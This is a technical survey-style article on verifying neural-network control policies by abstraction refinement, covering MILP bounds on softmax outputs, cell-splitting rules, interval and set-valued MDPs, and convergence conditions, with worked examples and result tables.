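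The directions matter because a policy rarely changes its behaviour along a horizontal or vertical line. A cruise-control policy might brake when the gap to the car in front is small for the current closing speed, so the border between braking and accelerating slants across the plane of gap and closing speed. Rectangles can follow a slanted border only as a staircase of small cells. Bacci needed 450 rectangles or 334 octagons to cover one region of such a policy, but only 25 octagons when he fitted their slopes to the border.

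The verifier builds its model forward from the starting region, which it splits until every piece passes a test on the action probabilities. For each piece and each action, it then encloses all possible next states in a new template polyhedron, splits that polyhedron in the same way, and continues for k steps. Each piece becomes a choice in the interval MDP, and each action becomes a transition whose interval bounds the action's probability anywhere in the piece. Solving the interval MDP for the worst choice at every step gives the upper bound on the probability of failure.

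### From network outputs to probability bounds

The network's last layer outputs a score for each action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of action j is e^xⱼ divided by the sum of e^xᵢ over all actions i, where xᵢ is the logit of action i. To bound these probabilities over a cell, Bacci and Parker first bound the logits with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers.

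The whole-number variables describe the ReLUs. Suppose a neuron receives the weighted sum u and outputs z. The program adds a variable b, which must be 0 or 1, and a constant M larger than any value in the network, with two constraints:

- 0 ≤ z − u ≤ M·b
- 0 ≤ z ≤ M·(1 − b)

If b is 0, the constraints force z to equal u and u to be at least 0. If b is 1, they force z to be 0 and u to be at most 0. The two cases reproduce the ReLU exactly. The solver then finds the largest and smallest value of each logit over the cell, which takes two optimisation problems per action.

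Softmax is not linear, so the verifier applies it after bounding the logits. An action's probability rises with its own logit and falls as the others rise. For an upper bound, the verifier sets the action's own logit to its maximum and all the others to their minima, and for a lower bound it does the reverse. If the logit for braking lies between 1 and 2 in some cell and the logit for accelerating lies between 0 and 1, the probability of braking is at most e²/(e² + e⁰), or 0.88, and at least e¹/(e¹ + e¹), or 0.50.

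Bacci and Parker's printed formula uses one minus the minimum for the other logits, apparently by mistake. In this example, it would cap the probability of braking at 0.73, which is too low for a state where the logits are 2 and 0.

Even the correct bounds can be too wide because they treat the logits as independent. If the logit for braking is exactly 1 higher than the logit for accelerating throughout the cell, the policy brakes with probability 0.73 everywhere, but the computed interval is still [0.50, 0.88]. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, write softmax in terms of the differences between logits and note that direct bounds on those differences may be tighter. Here the difference is always 1, so bounding it directly would give exactly 0.73.

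### The splitting rule, step by step

A cell's probability spread here means the largest gap between the computed upper and lower bounds on any one action's probability. The verifier splits every cell whose spread is above a threshold, φ, set by the user.

1. **Sample.** The verifier draws a fixed number of states from the cell and runs the network on each. Because the number stays the same, the samples become denser as the cells shrink.
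2. **Test.** If the sampled probabilities of some action already differ by more than φ, the verifier goes straight to the split. Otherwise it computes the MILP bounds, and it accepts the cell if they also give a spread of at most φ.
3. **Choose an action.** It takes the action whose sampled probabilities vary most and treats the choice as that action against all the others.
4. **Project.** For each template direction, it sorts the samples by how far along that direction they lie.
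5. **Try every cut.** It labels the samples before the cut 1 and those after it 0, then measures how badly the labels match the probabilities. The measure is binary cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over samples labelled 1 and −ln(1 − p) over samples labelled 0, where p is the probability of the chosen action.
6. **Split.** It cuts the cell at the position and in the direction with the lowest loss. Both parts must have at least a minimum size relative to the cell's width in that direction, which prevents the rule from shaving off one thin slice after another. The verifier then tests each part in the same way.

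Sampling saves time because running the network on the sampled states takes far less computation than solving the MILPs. The samples can only underestimate the true spread, so they can justify splitting a cell but not accepting it.

The samples also may not show where to cut. In the example where the policy always brakes with probability 0.73, the sampled spread is zero but the computed spread is 0.38. With φ at 0.33, the verifier would have to split the cell even though every sample would have the same probability.

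### A worked example with six samples

Suppose six samples along one direction have braking probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, in that order. Their spread is 0.90.

| Cut after | Loss | Spread before the cut | Spread after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd sample | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 3rd sample | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 4th sample | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The best cut comes after the third sample and reduces the spread from 0.90 to 0.15 on one side and 0.10 on the other. With φ at 0.33, both parts would pass the sampled test, and the verifier would then check them with MILP.

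When the cut moves past a sample, that sample's label changes from 0 to 1, so its contribution to the loss changes from −ln(1 − p) to −ln p, a difference of ln((1 − p)/p). This difference is negative when p is above one half and positive when p is below it. Moving the cut past the third sample, at 0.8, therefore lowers the loss, and moving it past the fourth, at 0.15, raises it, so the loss is lowest with the cut between them. Whenever the probabilities fall steadily along a direction, the loss is lowest where they cross one half. If they rise instead, they fall along the opposite direction, and the template of a bounded box always includes both directions.

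### When every probability is above one half

The bias toward one half can produce poor splits when the probabilities never cross it. For the samples 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55, a cut after the third would leave a spread of 0.10 on each side, but its loss is 0.51. The loss falls to 0.41 for a cut after the fourth sample, 0.34 after the fifth and 0.31 after the sixth, which leaves all the samples on one side. If both sides must contain a sample, the rule separates only the last one and leaves a spread of 0.35 among the other five.

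To handle this case, Bacci describes rescaling the sampled probabilities before looking for a cut, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The six samples become 1, 0.875, 0.75, 0.25, 0.125 and 0, so they cross one half between the third and fourth. The rule now cuts where the probability crosses the midpoint between the lowest and highest sampled values. When the samples are in order of probability, every cut therefore at least halves the spread of the chosen action's sampled probabilities.

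The method also weights the samples. If most of the sampled probabilities are nearly equal, they dominate the average, and the cut may miss the few that differ. The verifier therefore sorts the probabilities into bins and gives more weight to samples from bins that contain few samples.

Suppose ten samples have, in order, the probabilities 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, then 0.2 for the last six. If we ignore the rescaling, the unweighted loss is lowest with a cut after the first sample, but the remaining nine still range from 0.2 to 0.9. If each sample's weight is one divided by the number of samples in its bin, each 0.9 counts four times as much as each 0.2, and the best cut is after the fourth sample. The six samples after that cut all have the same probability, so that side may need no further splitting.

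Weighting the samples could not replace the rescaling. When the probabilities are already in order along a direction, a weight changes the size of each sample's effect on the loss but not its sign, so the best cut along that direction does not move.

### What the threshold controls

A low φ keeps the policy's bounds tight at each step, but small errors accumulate over a run. Bacci incorrectly argues that if the spread in an action's probability stays below φ at every step, the spread for a path of k steps stays below φᵏ. If an action has a probability between 0.5 and 0.6 at each of two steps, the probability of taking it both times lies between 0.25 and 0.36. That is a spread of 0.11, but with φ = 0.1, φ² is only 0.01.

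In the worst case, the range is 1 − (1 − φ)ᵏ, which grows with the number of steps k. For example, a spread of 0.1 at each of 20 steps allows a range of 0.88 over the whole path. A small φ therefore does not guarantee a useful bound on failure, and the verifier has to solve the interval MDP to find out how good it is.

Lowering φ also increases the number of cells. In a toy example, Bacci covered a bell-shaped probability surface with 111 octagons at φ = 0.3 but needed 573 at φ = 0.1.

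### Results on three control problems

Bacci and Parker tested the method on three small control tasks. In the first, a paddle must keep a ball bouncing, and the proof covers 20 steps. In the second, a car must keep a safe distance from the one in front for seven steps. In the third, the policy pushes an inverted pendulum left or right, or does nothing, and the proof covers six steps. Each run had a limit of three hours on a four-core computer.

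They also tried a shortcut that merges contained cells. When a newly computed cell lies entirely inside one the verifier has already visited, the model uses the larger cell instead. This saves work, and it remains sound because the larger cell includes every behaviour of the smaller one. However, the larger cell can also include dangerous behaviour that the smaller one lacks.

The table gives the computed upper bound on the probability of failure, followed by the model's build time in brackets. The bouncing-ball results are for the larger of two starting regions.

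| Problem | φ | Cell shape | With merging | Without merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, 20 steps | 0.1 | Rectangles | 0.63 (30 min) | 0.006 (91 min) |
| | 0.1 | Octagons | 0.0 (33 min) | 0.0 (111 min) |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | 0.5 | Rectangles | 0.62 (29 min) | 0.17 (64 min) |
| | 0.5 | Octagons | 0.12 (30 min) | 0.12 (52 min) |
| | 0.33 | Rectangles | 0.084 (85 min) | 0.040 (176 min) |
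| | 0.33 | Octagons | 0.078 (60 min) | 0.031 (152 min) |
| Pendulum, 6 steps | 0.5 | Rectangles | 0.057 (71 min) | 0.057 (69 min) |
| | 0.5 | Octagons | unfinished | unfinished |

In cruise control without merging, lowering φ from 0.5 to 0.33 made the bounds about four times tighter, as intended. It also took nearly three times as long and raised the number of rectangles from 3,981 to 11,334. The tables don't include simulated failure rates, so they don't show how much of the remaining 0.031 is real risk of failure and how much is looseness in the bound.

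Octagons gave bounds at least as tight as rectangles did wherever both finished. They also needed fewer cells when the verifier did not merge, but each octagon took longer to process. In the bouncing-ball runs without merging, the verifier spent about half a second on each octagon and 0.3 seconds on each rectangle. The extra work was too much for the pendulum, where no octagon run finished six steps, though rectangles did not finish seven either.

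The effect of merging depended on the task. For the bouncing ball with rectangles, it cut the time by two-thirds but raised the bound from 0.006 to 0.63. Other runs from the same starting region show that almost all of that 0.63 was an overestimate. For the pendulum, merging reduced the number of distinct cells from 5,436 to 1,494 and left the bound unchanged, but it saved no time.

Merging also worsened the results for fitted octagons. In cruise control with φ at 0.33, they gave a bound of 0.47 with merging and 0.038 without. Bacci attributes this to the size of fitted cells, which tend to be large and so absorb many of the smaller cells around them. He says that if a large cell touches an unsafe state, all the paths through the cells it absorbed are treated as potentially unsafe. He concludes that fitting the directions improved neither time nor precision. That is too harsh for the runs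 without merging, where the fitted octagons were the fastest of the three shapes at both values of φ, taking 113 and 48 minutes.

### Variation that does not affect safety

The rule's main weakness is that it ignores safety. Consider a cell in which a car is far from any obstacle and the probability of accelerating ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. If no sequence of actions could cause a crash in the remaining steps, a single cell would be enough for the proof. The rule would still split it several times, and every piece would add successors to the model.

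The opposite error, failing to split a cell that needs it, loosens the bound more. Suppose the policy brakes with probability 0.99 or more throughout another cell, but half of the cell's states are too close to the obstacle for braking to help. This cell is mixed, so only a split can resolve it, but the rule leaves it whole because its spread is at most 0.01. The verifier then has to treat every state in the cell as if it were too close for braking to help.

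Bacci saw this happen with the bouncing ball. Even with φ at 0.1, the rectangular abstraction produced some very large cells that contained most of the others the verifier visited. When one of these cells intersected an unsafe state, the failure bound rose sharply, but the verifier did not split the cell because its spread was within the threshold. A smaller φ might have split it, but with many more splits elsewhere. As future work, Bacci proposes splitting cells whose upper and lower bounds on failure are far apart, which would take into account a cell's effect on the verdict.

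In the rule's defence, it needs no model check between splits. Each cell can be assessed separately using samples and, when those are inconclusive, the MILP bounds. A rule based on the verdict requires building and solving a model to find which cells matter, then doing so again after splitting them. That analysis can take up most of the running time. In the probabilistic version of predicate abstraction, Vinzent and colleagues spent more than half the time analysing counterexamples in six of their 32 instances, and five of those six never finished. Their policies and environments were different, so these results don't show that splitting by spread would have been faster.

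Bacci and Parker's method was still slow, even though it avoided model checks. Their earlier tool, for deterministic policies whose actuators may fail, bounded the network in a different way. It took roughly 50 minutes to build a seven-step pendulum model that reached about 225,000 states after refinement. Bacci reports that the MILP calculations were orders of magnitude slower, and he attributes most of the pendulum timeouts to them and to the number of cells.

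### Later work on random policies

Few researchers have followed up the method directly. Vinzent and colleagues (2026) call research on the verification of probabilistic behaviour "scarce". For random policies over a fixed number of steps, they name only Bacci and Parker and one successor, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025). *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training* trains the network on cells from the start instead of splitting them to suit a finished network. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues omits Bacci and Parker from its table of methods, and only three of the methods it lists cover more than one step.

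Verifiers can avoid the spread when the environment is already a finite model. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) builds the Markov chain that a stochastic policy produces in a Markov decision process. This method needs no MILP encoding and works with any network architecture. For continuous states, the verifier still has to bound the policy over infinitely many states at once.

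Other recent work improves the interval MDP itself, but for systems with random dynamics rather than for random policies. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) presents a more general abstraction that gives tighter probability bounds. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri and Soudjani, 2026) builds a factored interval MDP from noisy observations of a system. Compared with a leading method that uses an ordinary interval MDP, this approach raised the guaranteed probability of meeting the specification by up to 25 percentage points and used as little as one twenty-third of the memory.

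## Can splits be aimed at the states that decide the verdict?

Bacci proposed splitting cells by their bound gap, U − L, where L and U are lower and upper bounds on the probability of failure in the remaining steps, each valid for every state in the cell. This would avoid splitting cells over harmless variation in the policy and concentrate the splits on the cells that stop the proof from finishing.

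### Safe, unsafe and undecided cells

If the permitted probability of failure is p, the two bounds sort cells into three classes:

- A cell is safe if U is at most p.
- It is unsafe if L is above p.
- It is undecided if p is at least L but below U.

Only undecided starting cells delay the verdict. With p at 0.2, a starting cell with bounds of 0.3 and 0.9 needs no more work, because all its states are unsafe. A cell with bounds of 0.19 and 0.21 is still undecided, although the gap is only 0.02.

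Bacci and Parker's way of counting partly unsafe cells can make the lower bound L too high. Gracia and Lahijanian (2026), in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, avoid this problem by drawing the cells so that none crosses the edge of the unsafe region. Where cells cannot follow the edge, a verifier can count those that cross it as failing when it computes U and as not failing when it computes L. It then solves the model twice, making every open choice as dangerous as possible for U and as safe as possible for L.

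### Tracing the gap to its source

Splitting an undecided starting cell often achieves nothing, because its gap may come from cells that runs reach later. To find the source, let Uⱼ(c) and Lⱼ(c) be the bounds for cell c with j steps left. Among the probabilities that the model allows for the next cell c′, let u(c′) be the choice that gives the upper bound and l(c′) the choice that gives the lower bound. Then:

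Uⱼ(c) − Lⱼ(c) = Σ u(c′) × [Uⱼ₋₁(c′) − Lⱼ₋₁(c′)] + Σ [u(c′) − l(c′)] × Lⱼ₋₁(c′)

The first sum is the part of c's gap that comes from the cells after it. The second is c's local gap, which comes from uncertainty about where c leads. Applying the equation to each next cell until the run ends breaks the starting cell's gap into local gaps, each weighted by the probability of being in that cell at that step. A cell's score is therefore its local gap multiplied by the probability of reaching it, added up over the steps if runs can visit the cell more than once.

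Suppose runs start in cell A and move to cell B with probability 0.9 or cell C with probability 0.1. On the next step, a run in B fails with a probability between 0.02 and 0.22, depending on where in B it is. A run in C fails with a probability between 0.10 and 0.90. Runs that survive this step are safe from then on.

| Cell | Bounds on failure | Gap | Local gap | Probability of reaching it | Score |
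|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.028 to 0.288 | 0.26 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

The scores add up to 0.26, which is A's gap. If p is 0.2, A is undecided, but splitting A alone would change nothing because its whole gap is inherited. C has the widest gap, but even knowing its failure probabilities exactly could not complete the proof. If every state in C failed with probability 0.10, A's upper bound would still be 0.208. Lowering B's upper bound from 0.22 to 0.12 would complete the proof by bringing A's upper bound down to 0.198.

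The score also avoids both errors of splitting by probability spread. When a car is far from any obstacle, every cell it can reach next has a failure probability of 0, so the local gap is 0 and the rule doesn't split the car's current cell, no matter how much the policy varies there. A cell that mixes safe and dangerous states has a large local gap even if the policy barely varies, so the rule splits it if runs are likely to reach it.

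The probability of reaching a cell may itself be uncertain, and the choice of probability can change which cell scores higher. If A moved to C with a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, C would score 0.24 and B 0.14 under the most dangerous choice, while C would score 0.08 and B 0.18 under the least dangerous one. The most dangerous choice is the relevant one for a safety proof, because it determines how much a small reduction in a cell's upper bound lowers the upper bound at the start.

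A high score shows where the gap arises, but not how much of it a split would remove or where in the cell to cut. The scores can also change after each round of splits, because new bounds can change which choices are most dangerous.

### Earlier rules based on values and bounds

The idea of weighting a cell by its effect on other cells comes from optimal control, where the aim is to compute a good controller. Munos and Moore (1999), in *Influence and Variance of a Markov Chain*, defined a state's influence as how much a change there affects the values of other states. In the example above, B's influence on A is 0.9, because raising B's failure probability by 0.01 raises A's by 0.009. They combined influence with variance, which measures how much the total future reward varies between runs from the same state. They demonstrated the resulting rule on a two-dimensional problem, driving a car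 up a hill, and on two four-dimensional problems, one involving a space shuttle and the other a meeting between aircraft.

A state known to fail with probability exactly 0.5 has the highest possible variance between failing and not failing, but its bound gap is zero. Variance made sense as a splitting measure for Munos and Moore because the systems they controlled were deterministic, so the randomness in their model came from dividing up the state space. For a stochastic policy, variance would also reflect the policy's own randomness, which splitting cannot reduce.

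Guaranteed lower and upper bounds came from probabilistic model checking. In *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010) studied systems in which some choices are still open, such as which action a controller will take. Grouping states into cells adds another open choice, namely which state in the cell the system is in. They kept these choices separate by modelling the abstraction as a game in which one player makes the system's choices and the other picks the state within the cell.

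Suppose a cell contains two states. In the first, the probability of failure is 0.1 if the controller brakes and 0.8 if it accelerates. In the second, the figures are 0.2 and 0.9. The game bounds the lowest failure probability any controller could achieve between 0.1 and 0.2, and the highest between 0.8 and 0.9. Each interval is only 0.1 wide, so splitting the cell would gain little. A method that treated the choice of action and the choice of state within the cell alike would produce a single interval from 0.1 to 0.9, which would make the cell look well worth splitting.

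Kattenbelt and colleagues based two automatic refinement methods on these gaps, and their prototype produced small but precise abstractions for many case studies. The prototype had to build the complete finite model before reducing it, but later work applied the game approach to cells made from predicates and from convex polyhedra. The model checker PRISM uses Kattenbelt and colleagues' technique to verify timed automata with random events. The method checks every possible controller at once. If the policy is fixed and no other choices remain, the highest and lowest true probabilities are equal, so an ordinary pair of bounds gives the same information as the game.

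*Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (Evangelidis, Vázquez and Gerasimou, 2026) uses a similar idea to compute controllers faster. It divides a finite Markov decision process into blocks and solves each one separately. When the controller should reach a goal, each state's value is the highest achievable probability of reaching it. The method splits a block when the difference between its highest and lowest values exceeds a threshold, which depends on how many times the method has already split that part of the model. On models with up to a million states, it was up to twice as fast as PRISM.

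This difference in values reflects real variation between states, because the method never merges states. The difference also does not depend on a permitted level p, so a block with values from 0.5 to 0.9 may be split even if the same verdict applies to all its states.

Two other methods are closer to the bound-gap rule. In 2013, Soudjani and Abate proposed adaptive gridding for verifying random processes with no controller left to choose, as is the case once a policy is fixed. In 2022, Dutreix, Huh and Coogan used refinement to compute controllers for detailed specifications of behaviour over time. Gracia and Lahijanian describe both methods as heuristics for improving the bounds and note that neither paper discusses whether refinement eventually reaches the best possible result.

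### When smaller intervals give a worse bound

Smaller cells do not always give tighter bounds. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and Petri (2026), in *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction*, found a simple counterexample while verifying stochastic automata, which are models with timers that run for random lengths of time, useful for describing faults and repairs. The method divides each timer's possible durations into intervals and picks an interval at random with the correct probability. An imagined adversary then chooses the exact duration within that interval.

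In the counterexample, timer x runs for between 3 and 4 seconds and timer y for between 0 and 4, with all durations in each range equally likely. The true probability that x finishes first is 1/8, because y must run for more than 3 seconds, which has probability 1/4, and x must then finish before y, which has probability 1/2. The first two rows of the table show the researchers' divisions of y's range, and the third keeps the cut from the first row and adds two more. The range of x is not divided in any row.

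| Intervals for y | Intervals in which x can finish first | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 2], [2, 4] | [2, 4] | 1/2 |
| [0, 1], [1, 3], [3, 4] | [1, 3], [3, 4] | 3/4 |
| [0, 1], [1, 2], [2, 3], [3, 4] | [2, 3], [3, 4] | 1/2 |

No interval in the second row is wider than those in the first, yet the bound is worse. Without the cut at 2, durations between 1 and 2, which could never let x finish first, share an interval with 3. The adversary can then choose 3 for both timers and break the tie in favor of x. The problem does not depend on this tie. With cuts at 1.1 and 3.1, the bound would be 0.725, still worse than 1/2.

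D'Argenio and colleagues suspect that the bounds would never get worse if refinement kept all the old cuts, as in the third row. Their tool instead gives every interval the same probability, so going from two intervals to three moves the existing cut. They also conjecture that the error disappears as the intervals shrink.

Their bounds ranged from tight to almost useless. In a small automaton with a true maximum probability of 0.75, increasing the intervals per timer from 20 to 100 lowered the upper bound from 0.775 to 0.755 but raised the number of states from 3,589 to 82,657. In a model of a queue, ten intervals per timer produced more than two million states, but the lower and upper bounds were 0.000 and 0.979.

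### How a split can spoil an interval MDP

With interval MDPs, keeping every old cut is not enough to prevent a worse bound. One common way of building them for systems with random disturbances starts by dividing the possible disturbances into parts with known probabilities. For each cell and each part, the verifier computes the reachable set for the next step. It then bounds the probability of moving to a particular cell:

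- The lower bound is the total probability of the parts whose reachable sets lie entirely inside that cell.
- The upper bound is the total probability of the parts whose reachable sets touch it.

Suppose there are two equally likely parts. From cell A, the first always leads to the failure region F and the second to the safe region S, so the true probability of failure is 0.5. Now suppose the verifier splits F into F1 and F2, and S into S1 and S2, so that each reachable set lies across a cut.

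| Next cells | Probability interval for each | Bounds on failure |
|---|---|---|
| F and S | exactly 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.5 |
| F1, F2, S1 and S2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |

After the split, no next cell contains a whole reachable set, so every lower bound is 0. Both F1 and F2 touch the first reachable set, so each has an upper bound of 0.5. The adversary can give both cells their maximum, which makes failure certain in the model because the model counts the probability of the first part twice. The adversary can instead make failure impossible by giving S1 and S2 their maximum.

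Gracia and Lahijanian use this double counting to prove that such interval MDPs may never converge, however small the cells become. Their proof concerns cells of uniform size and dynamics that widen some region of states in one step. Each reachable set from that region is then too wide to fit in one cell, even when the cells are made smaller. In their example, the probability of reaching a goal has bounds of 0 and 1 at every sufficiently small cell size, so a refinement loop that stops only when the gap between the bounds falls below 0.9 would run forever.

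Treating the whole goal or failure region as a single cell fixes the problem in the one-step example but not in longer runs, because there can be many cells from which failure is likely, and reachable sets can lie across the cuts between them.

The result applies only to this way of building interval MDPs. Some methods compute the tightest possible interval for each transition, which is feasible for certain simple systems, and Gracia and Lahijanian say that these methods converge. Bacci and Parker's interval MDP also avoids the double counting, because the adversary chooses only one piece of the region that an action leads to and so can't give the action's full probability to two pieces at once.

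Interval MDPs also remain popular for computing controllers. Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026) use one in *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* to find a set of acceptable policies, so that a controller can save energy as it runs while keeping its guarantee.

### Set-valued MDPs

A set-valued MDP prevents the double counting by grouping the cells that each part of the disturbance can lead to into a cluster. The model moves to each cluster with the probability of the corresponding part, and the adversary then chooses only where in the cluster the system ends up. In the example, the cluster of F1 and F2 and the cluster of S1 and S2 each have probability 0.5, so the lower and upper bounds on the probability of failure are both 0.5.

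The upper bound is also simple to compute. If P(i) is the probability of part i, then:

Uⱼ(c) = Σ P(i) × (the highest Uⱼ₋₁ of any cell in cluster i)

For the lower bound, the verifier uses the lowest Lⱼ₋₁ in each cluster. *Beyond Interval MDPs* proves that these bounds are at least as tight as the interval MDP's for the same cells and disturbance parts.

The formula also shows that extra splits never make a set-valued MDP worse if the verifier keeps all the old cuts. Splitting the starting cell or a disturbance part never enlarges the reachable sets, provided that the verifier encloses smaller regions at least as tightly as larger ones. Splitting a next cell replaces it with pieces whose upper bounds are no higher than its own. The highest value in each cluster therefore stays the same or falls.

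*Beyond Interval MDPs* compares the two models on simulated wheeled vehicles and on a heating system. The table gives the average gap between the lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states.

| Problem | Cells | Disturbance parts | Gap, interval MDP | Gap, set-valued MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, two variables | 901 | 145 | 0.156 | 0.083 |
| | 2,026 | 145 | 0.064 | 0.033 |
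| | 3,601 | 145 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| | 5,626 | 145 | 0.048 | 0.020 |
| Vehicle, three variables | 27,001 | 37 | 0.885 | 0.558 |
| | 27,001 | 101 | 0.497 | 0.260 |
| Heating in four rooms | 20,737 | 257 | 0.150 | 0.021 |

For the first vehicle, the interval MDP improved overall as the cells became smaller, although its gap stayed at 0.064 between 2,026 and 3,601 cells. Refinement can therefore help even without a convergence guarantee. For the vehicle with three variables, the improvement came from dividing the disturbance more finely while the number of cells stayed the same, so a rule that only splits states would not have produced it.

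The two vehicle problems involve computing a controller, but the heating system has a fixed one, so it is a verification problem like those in the earlier sections. The same algorithm handles both kinds of problem, because a fixed controller leaves only one action to choose from. In simulation, the heating system succeeded in essentially every run. From the same starting cells, the average guaranteed probability of success was 0.975 with the set-valued MDP and 0.857 with the interval MDP, so most of the gap between the interval MDP's guarantee and the simulated success rate came from looseness in the model.

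Computing the tighter bounds for the heating system took 6.8 minutes instead of 1.1 and used 0.54 gigabytes of memory instead of 0.20. But the set-valued MDP was faster on the two-variable vehicle with 5,626 cells, where it took 4.5 minutes and the interval MDP took 16.9.

### When do the bounds converge?

Gracia and Lahijanian give a general condition under which refinement is certain to succeed. For each cell and action, an abstraction allows a set of probability distributions over the next cells. The Wasserstein distance between two of these distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move across the state space to turn one into the other. The ambiguity diameter is the largest Wasserstein distance between any two distributions that the abstraction allows for the same safe cell and action.

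The condition, called vanishing ambiguity, is that this diameter shrinks to zero as the cells do. If it holds, the lower and upper bounds converge to the best achievable probability, and refinement narrows the gap between them to any chosen size above zero in finite time.

The earlier example with F and S shows why the interval MDP can fail this condition. The adversary can move all the probability from the safe region to the failure region, so the ambiguity diameter is at least the distance between the regions, and using smaller cells does not reduce that distance.

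In a set-valued MDP, the adversary can move probability only within a cluster, and the clusters shrink along with the cells and disturbance parts. Suppose that no cell or disturbance part is more than 2η across, and that changing the state and the disturbance by a total of d changes the next state by at most K × d. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that the ambiguity diameter is then at most (4K + 2)η. If K is 2, for example, the limit is 10η. Halving the maximum width of the cells and disturbance parts halves the limit.

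The first test was a heating problem with one variable and a limit of 20 steps. The set-valued MDP reduced the gap to within 0.02 in eight rounds of refinement, ending with 1,280 cells and 256 disturbance parts. The interval MDP did not improve. In a second test, with a cart moving in two dimensions for up to 60 steps, the interval MDP's bounds stayed close to 0 and 1 over much of the state space.

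Vanishing ambiguity is sufficient for convergence, but the researchers have not shown that it is necessary. An abstraction that fails the condition might still give the right answer for a particular property.

### Assumptions that learned policies may break

The theorem assumes a fully known system, a fixed number of steps and dynamics that do not jump. It also requires random disturbances that spread the next state over a continuous range, without concentrating too much probability near any one point. Under these assumptions, the probability of failure changes gradually across the state space, so a small enough cell contains only states with similar failure probabilities.

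Bacci and Parker's systems do not meet the last requirement, because a predictable environment and a finite set of actions allow only finitely many next states from any given state. The probability of failure can jump at a border inside the safe region. If every run that starts on one side of the border fails and none that starts on the other side does, any cell that crosses the border has a gap of 1, however small the cell is. Such a cell is mixed, and splitting may never eliminate all the mixed cells.

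A policy that always takes its highest-scoring action causes a similar difficulty. Even if the environment changes smoothly, the closed loop can jump where the policy switches actions. So the theorem does not automatically cover a fixed neural policy, even in an environment with suitable disturbances.

Refinement may never reach a verdict, even when the bounds converge. Suppose the true probability of failure from a starting state is exactly the permitted level of 0.2. Refinement might narrow the bounds to 0.199 and 0.201, and then to 0.1999 and 0.2001, without ever proving that the state is safe. The loop can stop when the gap is small enough, but the result is then an estimate instead of a verdict. Predicate refinement over bounded integers avoids endless splitting only because it eventually runs out of states to separate.

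The bounds are sound at every stage, even if a later stage produces looser ones. A verifier can therefore keep the lowest upper bound and the highest lower bound it has found for each state. In the timer example, it would keep the bound of 1/2 and ignore the later 3/4. The reported bounds would never get worse, although they might stop improving before they reach the true probability.

Splitting only the cells with high scores can also violate a condition of the theorem. Gracia and Lahijanian allow the choice of cells to depend on earlier results, but the size of the largest cell must shrink towards zero, and a cell whose score stays low might never be split. A verifier could meet this condition by splitting the largest cell every few rounds and choosing cells by score in the other rounds, though some of the splits would not help decide the verdict.

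## How are regions split when the verifier follows reachable sets?

If the policy always takes the same action in the same state and the environment has no random events, a verifier does not need probabilities. It can follow a set of states forward in time instead of building a finite model. It starts with a box, which gives every state variable a lower and an upper limit, and computes a new box containing every state the closed loop could occupy one step later. If no box up to step k touches the unsafe region, no run fails within k steps. If a box does touch it, this may be a false alarm, so the verifier splits a box and tries again.

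### How the boxes grow

At each step of the simplest version, the verifier bounds the network's output over the current box, then applies the dynamics to every combination of a state in the box and an action within the bounds.

Suppose the state is a number x, the policy chooses the action −x/2, and the next state is x plus the action. Each step then halves x, so runs that start in [−1, 1] are in [−0.25, 0.25] after two steps. States with x ≥ 2 are unsafe.

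Over the box [−1, 1], the action lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the computed next box is [−1.5, 1.5]. The upper end comes from adding the action 0.5 to the state 1, but the policy takes that action only at −1. The second step starts from this larger box, where the action lies between −0.75 and 0.75. The computed box becomes [−2.25, 2.25], which touches the unsafe region even though the true set halves at each step.

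The verifier can now split the starting box at 0. From the half [0, 1], the action lies between −0.5 and 0, the next box is [−0.5, 1], and the one after that is [−1, 1.25]. The other half gives the mirror image, so the proof succeeds.

| Starting boxes | Computed range after two steps | Excess on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−2.25, 2.25] | 2 |
| 2 | [−1.25, 1.25] | 1 |
| 4 | [−0.75, 0.75] | 0.5 |

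A more accurate calculation would make these splits unnecessary. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) explains how the verifier α,β-CROWN bounds a function between two linear functions of its inputs instead of between two numbers. Given the policy and the dynamics as a single function, α,β-CROWN would compute x − x/2 as x/2, with no error.

Real networks are nonlinear, however, so linear bounds can't match them exactly. If the input to a ReLU neuron ranges from −1 to 1, the tightest linear upper bound is (x + 1)/2, which is 0.5 at x = 0, where the neuron's output is 0. Enclosing the set in an upright box can also add error, called wrapping error. If a square with sides of length 2 turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has sides of about 2.83. If that box then turns by another 45 degrees, the upright box around it has sides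 of 4, although the true set is again an upright square with sides of 2.

### Widest side, or slope times width?

The earliest approach divided each input's range evenly. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) tried between 10 and 50 divisions for each of a network's two inputs. The computed output set became tighter with each increase, but the number of boxes rose from 100 to 2,500. Later methods split boxes one at a time, and only where the current bounds fail to prove the property.

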